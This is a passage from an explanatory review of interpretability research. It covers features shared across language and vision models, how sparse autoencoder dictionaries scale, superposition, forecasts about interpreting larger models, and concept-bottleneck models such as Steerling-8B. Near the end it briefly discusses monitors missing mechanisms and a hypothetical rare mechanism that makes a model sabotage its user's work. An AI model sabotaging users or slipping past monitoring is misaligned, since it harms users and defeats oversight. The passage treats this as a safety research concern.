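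Some of this agreement comes from the training. In an earlier version, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement to reconstruct one model from another's strengths. Each model's reconstruction was almost as good as before, but the typical correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698. A common list can therefore reconstruct each model well even when the models don't agree closely. The figure of 59 shared features measures how many features models can share when training encourages it, not how many researchers would find in common if they studied each model separately.

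A stronger test is to add a new model after fixing the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues did this with Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer. They trained only a new encoder and decoder for it, and reconstruction was as good as with the model's own autoencoder. They also left out each of the original models in turn and added it later. On average, reconstruction for these models was 98 per cent as good as with their separate autoencoders. In six features they examined closely, the added models responded to the same contexts as the original ones. Researchers can therefore reuse at least some feature descriptions instead of studying each new model from scratch.

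Only 17 per cent of features had a description that identified them clearly in at least one model. Those descriptions remained fairly accurate in the other models, with an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1.

Features with the same meaning may also have different effects. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each feature reflects the input and how strongly it promotes particular outputs. These scores had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Strengthening a shared feature generally moved all the models towards the same concept, but some features that detected single tokens had no such effect in any of them.

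These models all have about 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether size changes how much they share. Ognev and colleagues note that they did not test larger models. To measure the effect of size, researchers could train shared dictionaries for groups of small, medium and large models, using the same data and settings, and compare the loss from sharing in each group.

### Shared circuits in vision models

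Researchers can also use a common dictionary to compare circuits. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the cross-layer transcoder, the tool used for the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so that its features cover several layers of two vision models. For a class such as "rabbit", they found the circuit each model uses and kept the features that appear in both circuits.

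For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features were enough to produce 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than similar activations, because it shows that the shared features can perform most of the task. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, so two models can have the same feature and differ in whether they use it for a particular class.

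The researchers also transferred the ability to recognise a class from one vision model to another without training the second model further, so an edit based on shared features can carry over between vision models. But recognising one class is a narrow task, and language models may share less of the computation they use to produce a long answer.

### Whether large models contain the features of small ones

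A large model could contain every feature of a small one and still have a low overlap with it. Suppose a small model has 10,000 features and a large one has 50,000, including all of those 10,000. Only a fifth of the large model's features have a match in the small one, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.2. The falling fraction of Rosetta neurons in larger models is also compatible with this.

To test containment, researchers would have to report matches in both directions and use a dictionary large enough to include the larger model's extra features. Lan and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This is enough to show that the two models have related features, but dictionaries of the same size can't show how many more features the larger model has. A feature in the small model could also split into several narrower ones in the larger model, and one-to-one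 matching might then miss it.

Findings about how a model does a task may carry over to other models more easily than findings about which parts of the model do it. For example, the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied do the name task in much the same way, although their circuits differ in size. A researcher could start with an explanation of how a small model does the task and test it by ablation in a larger one.

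There is less evidence that edits transfer between models of different sizes. Lan and colleagues suggest that the similar arrangement of features could help researchers transfer *steering vectors*, which are directions they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but they did not test this. Ognev and colleagues changed the behaviour of several models through the same features, but only in models of similar size. A direct test would strengthen one shared feature in a small and a large model from the same family, then compare both the intended change and the damage to performance on other tasks.

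## How large a feature dictionary does a larger model need?

A larger model may have features that a smaller one lacks, but two dictionaries of the same length cannot show how many. Researchers can instead vary the length and measure how many entries it takes to describe each model equally well. When OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024, larger models needed longer dictionaries. The extra entries may not correspond to extra features, because a dictionary's entries need not match the model's features one to one.

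### How training limits the active entries

The usual way to train a sparse autoencoder is to minimise the squared error of its reconstruction x̂ plus the total of the strengths, with a weight λ that the researchers choose:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

A higher λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also pushes every strength towards zero, including those that should be high. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest strengths for each token. This also makes it possible to hold k constant while changing the length of the dictionary.

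In large dictionaries, many entries die during training, meaning they stop activating on any text. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the entries in these experiments died. To reduce this, the researchers changed the encoder's starting values and trained dead entries to reconstruct the remaining error. In their largest dictionary, which had 16 million entries and described activations from GPT-4, only 7 per cent were dead.

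### How error falls as the dictionary grows

A dictionary scaling law is a formula, fitted to many trained autoencoders, that gives the reconstruction error for a dictionary of n entries. For GPT-4, with k held constant, Gao and colleagues found

error = A·n^(−α) + B,

where the error is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. All three constants depend on k. At k = 50, the fit gives A ≈ 1.68, α ≈ 0.18 and B ≈ 0.19. A dictionary of 1 million entries would then miss 33 per cent of the variance, and one of 10 million would miss 28 per cent. Halving the first term takes about 46 times as many entries, and the second term stays at 19 per cent however long the dictionary gets.

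They also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, so these results are the most direct evidence on how dictionary size depends on model size. At k = 32, larger models needed more dictionary entries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

But k, the number of dictionary entries used for each token, also stayed at 32. If a larger model has more features active at each token, 32 entries will describe its activations less well, however long the dictionary is. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so 32 directions cover a smaller part of the space. The result could therefore mean that larger models use more features at once, rather than that they have more features in total. Repeating the comparison with a higher k for larger models would help separate these explanations.

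Large dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens an autoencoder needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. If the work per token grows in proportion to n, a dictionary ten times as large takes about 45 times as much compute. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) gives a newer scaling law that counts distinct activations separately from the total number shown in training, including repeats. The distinction matters because researchers can reuse stored activations, though with diminishing returns.

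### Which concepts get an entry

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, May 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. An average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones.

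To find out which concepts had entries, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. Common concepts usually had an entry and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. For the longest dictionary, this frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

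The autoencoders' training text was very similar to Sonnet's own, so a rare concept might lack an entry because the autoencoder seldom saw it or because Sonnet never learned a separate feature for it. The London boroughs suggest the first explanation, since Sonnet could list all of them but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent. Even without an entry for a concept, the autoencoder can represent it by combining other entries. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

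### Reaching concepts ten times rarer

Suppose the concept of rank r appears with frequency

p(r) = C·r^(−s),

and an ideal dictionary of N entries covers the N most common concepts. A concept ten times rarer than the one at rank r has rank r′, where r′^(−s) = r^(−s)/10, so r′ = 10^(1/s) · r. The dictionary has to grow by the factor 10^(1/s).

| Decline in frequency, s | Growth needed | Length, starting from 1 million |
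|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 million |
| 0.74 | 22 times | 22 million |
| 0.57 | 57 times | 57 million |

The slower the decline, the more concepts lie between one frequency and a tenth of it. When s = 1, the decline follows Zipf's law, a common pattern in language. This fits the Anthropic result, in which the threshold frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of live entries. On that basis, the researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries, some 80 times as many as their largest had, to give a concept that appears once in a billion tokens its own entry.

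The last two values of s come from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). The researchers measured how often entries were active in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models. These values describe entries, so they apply to concepts only if each concept has exactly one entry.

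### Splitting and combining

One concept often has several entries. Anthropic's dictionary of 1 million entries had one for San Francisco, while the 4 million dictionary had two and the 34 million dictionary had eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it may have lowered Haiku's measured overlap between languages. Other entries were new, such as a group for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

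In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell these cases apart by adding an entry from a longer dictionary to a shorter one for the same model. The error fell if the entry carried information that the shorter dictionary lacked, and rose if the entry mostly duplicated what was already there. Entries that pointed in a very different direction from everything in the shorter dictionary tended to reduce the error, so the researchers used direction as a quick test.

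In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 were new by this test compared with a dictionary of 768, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 largely covered the same information as the smaller dictionary. At this size, most of the increase in entries added new information, but some of it represented old information more finely.

Entries can also combine features that the model represents separately. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features. An autoencoder with nine entries can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own entry. The sparsity penalty favours this because one entry is then active instead of two. With twenty colours and twenty shapes, the same strategy would produce 400 entries for 40 features.

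### Absorption

In feature absorption, a specific entry replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one should be active. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that begin with S and another for snakes. Since "snake" always begins with S, the autoencoder can include the direction for S in the snake entry and leave the general entry inactive on that word. This uses one fewer active entry, but the general entry now has an exception that its description doesn't suggest.

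*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and received higher automated interpretability ratings. Absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct activations from smaller dictionaries nested within the full one. All the autoencoders were trained on the same amount of data, so absorption may have worsened partly because the larger dictionaries had too little training.

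Absorption can hide general mechanisms. If researchers use larger dictionaries for larger models, the general entries may have more exceptions, which would make the larger model look more specialised even if its features are as broad as the smaller model's.

### Curved families of features

Some properties need more than one direction. The days of the week form a cycle, and in GPT-2 a group of dictionary entries reconstructs the activations for their names as a loop. A family of related activations that forms a continuous shape is called a *feature manifold*. An autoencoder can describe any point on a circle with four entries pointing up, down, left and right. It can also use dozens of entries that each cover a short arc, so that fewer have to be active at once. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added entries,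 up to dozens.

They then calculated how an autoencoder would divide its entries if every feature had this kind of shape. Let the frequency of feature i be proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and let its loss with nᵢ entries be proportional to nᵢ^(−β). The best allocation gives each additional entry to the feature where it reduces the total loss most. There are two outcomes:

- If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one entry grows in proportion to the dictionary's length N.
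- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because common features keep absorbing entries.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary ten times as long finds only five times as many features. A single curved feature can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature had this kind of loss curve, a dictionary of 100 million entries found 3 million features.

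Whether this happens in real models depends on the shapes of their features. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could take up at least 10,000 entries. When the distance from the centre also varied, which the researchers consider more realistic, adding entries stopped helping at about two per dimension. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in real models. They also checked dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and did not find the very large fraction of entries pointing in almost the same direction that would be expected if many of them covered neighbouring parts of one curve.

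The value of α is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on the slopes they measured in Gemma Scope. But in their formula the slope is 1 + α, so slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 would make α negative and imply the harmless case. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models' error falls with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, which would allow the problem if β is as low as 0.05. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

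### No single correct length

Splitting, absorption and curvature would matter less if dictionaries converged on one list of features as they grew longer. Leask and colleagues looked for a *canonical* set of units, one that is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be broken down further. Longer dictionaries contain new entries, so the shorter ones are incomplete. To test whether entries could be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction as a sum of about four items from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into items including science, famous people and Germany.

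Given only the descriptions of the items, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The items also resembled the entries of a shorter dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. Entries in long dictionaries are therefore often combinations of broader ones. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein entry may also contain something specific to Einstein. The study covered two models and did not test dictionaries with millions of entries. It recommends trying several lengths and choosing the one that suits the task. These results, together with the differences between autoencoders trained from different random starts, mean that the size of any one dictionary cannot serve as a count of a model's features.

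Two later papers are more optimistic. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are built from a fixed set of basic features. It proves that, on well-behaved data, a dictionary too short to hold them all still approximately recovers some of them, and that lengthening it adds the more common features first. A very short dictionary might contain a mixed entry like "sidewalk tree", but once a basic feature has its own entry, that entry should remain as the dictionary grows. Researchers can test the theory by checking whether such entries remain intact, unlike the broad entries that split in practice.

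*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks with 64 hidden neurons on problems that limit how many features can be meaningful. As the dictionaries grew to sixteen times the number of neurons, the measured number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a penalty ten times weaker, the number kept growing. The paper concludes that absolute counts depend on the settings, but that researchers can compare networks analysed in the same way. Real language models may not have such a clear plateau, because they have far more features, many of them very rare.

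### The error that remains

Even very large dictionaries leave out some of what the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-entry dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, because that measure compares the damage with the far greater damage caused by setting all the activations to zero.

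Adding entries to a feature dictionary brings less improvement as the dictionary grows. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, doubling the number of entries from 768 to 1,536 cut the squared error by 18 per cent, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 cut the error by 6 per cent. However, all of these dictionaries were trained on 300 million tokens, and the largest might have improved with more.

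Part of the remaining error may come from the shape of the activations. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope. They also estimated the number of independent ways in which each layer's activations vary locally, called the *intrinsic dimension*, and how sharply the activations curve. As the dictionary grew, error fell most slowly in the layers with high curvature. For layers left out of the fit, measures of shape also predicted the rate of this fall better than layer depth did.

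In real models, dimension and curvature rise together, so Zaher and colleagues trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes where they could vary each separately. For shapes with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature explained 9 per cent. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, explaining 51 per cent of the variation, compared with 23 per cent for dimension. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly. On a curved surface, a sum of a few straight directions leaves some error, just as a few flat tiles cannot exactly cover a globe. The researchers do not claim that this error would persist with an infinitely large dictionary.

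Larger models would need longer dictionaries, even with no more concepts, if their activations were more curved or had a higher intrinsic dimension. This might explain some of the GPT-4 result. The Gemma study cannot test this explanation because it analysed the two model sizes separately and the dictionary lengths available at every layer differed between them.

### How many features fit in a given width

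Theory also gives an estimate of how many features a larger model could hold, based on the model's width m, the number of dimensions in its residual stream. If features could not overlap, a model of width 1,000 could hold 1,000 of them. Superposition allows more, but the features then interfere with each other.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small artificial network trained to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then recover the features. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the network's weights. The network represented only the most common features when superposition was weak, and all the features, with overlapping directions, when it was strong.

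The overlap has a lower limit. If a network stores ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. The minimum is about 0.03 for a width of 1,000 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000. Arrangements that reach the limit exist only for up to m(m + 1)/2 directions. In the artificial network, the number of strongly represented features was in fact about m²/2, until the list ran out. That would be 500,000 features at a width of 1,000 and 50 million at 10,000, so ten times the width gives room for a hundred times as many features.

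What a larger model gains depends on whether superposition is weak or strong. With weak superposition, the error comes from missing features, so a wider network improves by adding rarer ones. This resembles the theory that models learn skills in order of frequency. With strong superposition, the network already represents every feature, and the error comes from interference between them. This interference is proportional to the square of their overlap, which scales as 1/m, where m is the network's width. Doubling the width therefore halves the error without adding any features. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and that their error falls with width as this scaling predicts.

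If this is right, some of the advantage of larger models comes from representing the same features more cleanly. But the artificial network starts with a fixed list of features and has no layers that compute anything from them. A real model could both store its existing features more cleanly and learn new ones. Also, m²/2 is a capacity, and a model may not fill it.

### The open dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

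The dictionary sizes in the largest recent public collections are not based on any estimate of how many features each model has. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, which covers five Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 entries for every layer of every model, and of up to 1 million for four selected layers. The largest model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but its dictionaries are the same sizes.

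*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a collection of feature dictionaries for seven models. The number of entries is usually 16 times the model's width, which gives about 32,000 for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 80,000 for one of 27 billion. Two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters in total, have the same width as the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They also have 32,000-entry dictionaries, plus longer ones of 128,000 entries to capture finer detail. The 27-billion-parameter model has a width of 5,120, so its theoretical capacity of m²/2 is about 13 million features. Its dictionary therefore has entries for less than 1 per cent of the features that might fit.

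Even the largest of these dictionaries are much smaller than the largest from 2024, which had 16 million entries for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. One reason is compute, since both collections cover every layer instead of one. Priorities have also changed. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues still list feature splitting and how much autoencoders miss among the open problems.

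Gemma Scope 2 uses the same dictionary lengths for every model, so it would allow a better test of the effect of model size than the GPT-4 series did. Researchers could hold length constant, vary the number of active entries, and see whether error is still higher for the larger models. They could also check whether the entries for larger models are active in fewer kinds of text.

### Longer dictionaries and shared features

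Dictionary growth favours neither the view that sharing increases with scale nor the view that the shared part shrinks. The GPT-4 series fits the second view if the extra entries stand for narrow features that only larger models have. But larger models could also need more entries because, for example, more features are active at once, there are more curved families, or the features they share with smaller models are split into more entries.

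A large dictionary can also contain very general entries. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found many that were active for the same concept in several languages, and in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Others were narrower. Entries for elements of Python code were partly active for Java, a similar language, but not for more distant ones such as Haskell. Anthropic did not make the same measurements on a smaller model, so these examples do not show whether the share of general entries changes with model size.

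Even if every extra dictionary entry represented a new feature, most of the new features would be rare. The shared features could still account for most of the model's computation, as in the theory that models learn skills in order of frequency.

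## What the trends predict about interpreting future models

Before most of these measurements existed, researchers were already forecasting how hard future models would be to understand. One early forecast came from Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that his account was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed.

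In Olah's picture, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger models are much harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. More powerful models can represent the full concepts, so they become easier to interpret again. Olah expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance. After that, a model's concepts might still be crisp but become alien to people.

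Later work gives some support to the middle of this picture. In Liu, Liu and Gore's theory of superposition, features interfere less in wider networks, much as Olah supposed. Dravid and colleagues found a similar improvement, but only among neurons that recur across models.

The turning point is harder to locate than it seemed in 2019. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments but lags behind them in choosing goals. If concepts do become alien beyond human level, this could happen years earlier in some subjects than in others.

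In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues instead predicted that mechanisms would become harder to guess in advance as models grew more sophisticated, making researchers more dependent on tools that can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for. Both forecasts could be right. For example, the addition feature that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku work out the publication year of a volume of the journal *Polymer* represents a simple idea, but few people would have thought to look for it in a citation.

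### Tests of the forecasts

Olah's example of a stronger model with clearer concepts was InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, which he compared with AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a tenth as many parameters, so the example concerns capability rather than size.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested whether the improvement had continued. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. If people can choose correctly, the unit probably responds to something they can recognise. The study collected more than 120,000 responses on 767 units in nine models, and found no benefit from larger models or larger datasets. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest ones seemed harder.

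This result counts against the forecast, at least for single units in vision models. But a model could represent a concept clearly across many units, which this test would miss. The result is also compatible with the improvement that Dravid and colleagues found, because matched neurons are a shrinking fraction of the total and the average neuron need not become clearer.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested 11 vision models on pictures of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. It used five methods to explain individual predictions with heatmaps of the pixels that influenced them, and measured how well the heatmaps agreed with regions that people had marked, such as the infected part of a lung. In most comparisons, smaller models' heatmaps were as good as larger models' or better. Some models predicted accurately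 even though their heatmaps hardly overlapped with the marked regions.

A poor score here could mean either that the heatmap misrepresents what the model used, or that the model used something outside the marked region, such as a label on the X-ray. In the second case, the heatmap is correct and has exposed a fault in the model. The study also covers a narrow range of sizes, since the largest model in each of the three families has less than four times as many parameters as the smallest. Heatmaps don't show how a model uses the regions they highlight, so the study provides little evidence about circuits.

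*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of interpretability methods on a large language model. It examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard methods of the time still worked at this size, and the researchers used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that determine the letter. Explaining what the heads represent was harder, and the researchers only partly succeeded. The heads seemed partly to track whether an option came first, second or third in the list, but this explained their behaviour less well when the usual letters were replaced with random ones. Because the researchers studied only one model, they could not tell whether a smaller one would have been easier to interpret.

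### How total effort could grow

None of these studies measured the total work of explaining a model. A simple calculation shows what that work would depend on. Let M be the number of distinct mechanisms in a model, S the number that researchers can carry over from earlier models, and c the effort of explaining one. The total effort is then

E = c · (M − S).

Nobody has counted the distinct mechanisms in a large language model, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a small model has 1,000 mechanisms and each takes one day to explain. Researchers then study a model ten times as large, and later one a hundred times as large. Each time, 80 per cent of the explanations from the previous model carry over. The number of mechanisms grows in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.6 in the slow case and 1.1 in the fast case.

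| Model size | Mechanisms, slow case | New work, slow case | Mechanisms, fast case | New work, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 days | 1,000 | 1,000 days |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,200 days | 12,600 | 11,800 days |
| 100 | 15,800 | 12,700 days | 158,500 | 148,400 days |

A model 100 times as large takes about 13 times as much work to interpret in the slow case and about 148 times as much in the fast case, where effort grows faster than model size. The slow exponent is within the range that Dravid and colleagues found for matched neurons, but the total number of mechanisms could grow at quite a different rate.

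Each mechanism may also become harder to explain. If the number of mechanisms grows as xᵃ and the effort to explain each one grows as xᵇ, where x is model size, total effort grows faster than the model whenever a + b is greater than 1. In the slow case, this happens if each tenfold increase in model size makes a mechanism take more than about 2.5 times as long to explain. Tigges and colleagues found circuits with more components in larger Pythia models, and these could take longer to explain.

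When models keep growing, carrying explanations over from one model to the next saves only about 20 per cent of the work at each step in the slow case and 6 per cent in the fast case, because most of the larger model's mechanisms are new. The work still grows at the same rate. But if the next model has the same number of mechanisms as the last one, carrying over 80 per cent of the explanations saves 80 per cent of the work.

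### Three goals with different costs

The calculation applies to a full account of a model, which is the most demanding goal. Hubinger reported that Olah thought such an account was possible, through a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the model. Even if a small set of shared mechanisms produced most of the model's behavior, a full account would also have to explain every mechanism the model rarely uses.

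Finding one known mechanism takes much less work. Someone who wants to know how a model chooses the letter of an answer does not need to explain how it translates Arabic. The work depends on c and hardly at all on M, the number of mechanisms. A model's design may matter more than its size, since design seems to affect how many parts a circuit uses. But researchers have to know which mechanism to look for. If mechanisms do become harder to guess, this approach will be unable to explain a growing share of what a model does, even if each search stays manageable.

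A third goal is to monitor a few representations that many circuits share, such as the J-space. The effort this takes depends mainly on how many representations people monitor and how often they have to recalibrate the tools, and it could increase very little as models grow. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still do several tasks almost normally after researchers removed J-space directions. Even a monitor that reads the shared representations perfectly could therefore miss a mechanism that never writes to them.

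If a larger model has more shared features but far more narrow ones, monitoring becomes more informative while a full account becomes much longer.

### Training a model to be interpretable

All of this assumes that researchers start with a finished model and try to work out what training produced. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead trained models to make their predictions through a list of named concepts. They reported that these models became easier to interpret as training compute increased.

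They first needed labels. Their annotation system extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and marked which of these appear in each passage of the training text. They then inserted a *concept module* between the last layer of the transformer and the step that turns its output into word scores. The module splits the final activation h into three parts:

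h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second part, u, is a similar sum over a much longer list of unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the next step is linear, every possible word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. During training, the researchers randomly dropped the residual so that the model would not rely on it.

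Four metrics measure whether the module works as intended:

- **Concept loss** is the error in predicting which named concepts appear in a passage.
- **Independence loss** measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts are correlated. It is low when they carry different information.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a word's score, ignoring plus and minus signs, that comes from k and u instead of the residual.
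- **Concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes fit its name.

Training directly encourages the first three. The fourth is a more independent test because the training objective doesn't connect a concept's name with particular words.

Madsen and colleagues trained models over three orders of magnitude of compute. Some were autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, and others were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens within a block. All four metrics improved with more compute in both kinds of model. For a given amount of compute, concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, while alignment depended mainly on the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to trade one kind of interpretability against another.

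### The check at 8 billion parameters

To test whether the trends continue, the team used the smaller diffusion models to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. They made one set of predictions from total training compute alone and another from the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. The second approach had fitted the smaller models better.

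| Metric | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Concept contribution and alignment came out close to both predictions. Independence loss was better than the prediction from compute, which Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but about two and a half times as high as the prediction from parameters and tokens. We can't yet tell from the small models how quickly this metric improves.

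The concept loss is hard to judge. The team reports that the prediction from compute was within 0.0004 of the measured value, but 0.0004 is about a fifth of that value. The loss is also averaged over 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage, so even a crude guess gets a low loss. For example, if every passage contained ten of the concepts, a model that gave each concept the same probability, 10 in 33,000, would have a loss of about 0.003.

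A more serious limitation of concept contribution is that it counts named and unnamed concepts together. Suppose the named concepts contribute 3 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones 2, and the residual 1. The metric is then 5/6, or 83 per cent. It would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.5 and the unnamed ones 4.5, although a person would understand much less of the prediction. The metric measures how much of the score passes through the module, and people would still have to find out what the unnamed concepts mean.

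The loss of capability seems modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The module's share of all parameters falls from about 89 per cent in a 10-million-parameter model to 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the model grows.

The fixed list also affects what the scaling result means. A small model has to fit directions for 33,000 concepts into a short vector, and a larger model has more room for the same concepts, so we would expect some improvement in the metrics from width alone. If larger models also learn new concepts, these will go into the unnamed part. The experiment therefore shows that models can represent a given set of human concepts more clearly as they grow, but not that this set covers a constant share of what they learn.

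### Whether this carries over to ordinary models

The result for autoregressive models is encouraging because it shows the approach does not depend on the unusual diffusion design. But the metrics are meaningful only for models with a concept module. Training an ordinary model does not reward keeping any list of human concepts separate and readable, so its representations could become clearer, more tangled or less like human concepts as it scales, and none of these outcomes would contradict Madsen and colleagues.

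Even in Steerling-8B, the module explains only the last step. It can show that a concept raised a word's score, but not how the layers below, which are still an ordinary transformer, arrived at that concept. When the model adds two numbers, for example, the module might list a concept for arithmetic without showing how the model worked out the answer. Researchers would still need circuit analysis to find that out.

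Steerling-8B also took far less computation to train than the most capable models. It took 7.6 × 10²² operations, so we would have to extrapolate the trend over another three orders of magnitude to reach 10²⁶, which some governments and companies have discussed as a threshold for regulation.

### Explaining a model at a chosen level of detail

Researchers could also reduce the effort by leaving details unexplained if they can show that those details do not matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing methods for this from physics. "Scale" here means the level of detail in a description, not the size of a model.

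In physics, renormalisation starts with a detailed description of a system and averages over the finest details. It then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarser description predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating these steps separates the details that matter at large scales from those that don't. This is why physicists can predict the behaviour of many materials without following every atom.

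For neural networks, Greenspan and colleagues want methods that find the natural levels of detail in a model, measure which features matter at each level, and bound how much the ignored details could change the result. They compare this with enlarging the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, where one feature for scientists may split into features for Einstein and Turing. For some purposes the single feature is enough. In the effort calculation, a reliable method would replace M, the total number of mechanisms, with the much smaller number that matter at the chosen level.

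So far this is a research agenda, not a working tool. Physical systems usually have an obvious measure of scale, such as distance or energy, but a language model has several candidates, including text length and the strength of different patterns in its activations. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks strictly fit the physical theory.

Rare mechanisms also make safety a difficult application. A mechanism that is active once in ten million prompts has almost no effect on average behaviour, so a method that ranks mechanisms by their average effect would discard it, even if it makes the model sabotage its user's work. A useful guarantee would have to limit the worst-case damage, which is why the proposal aims to do so.

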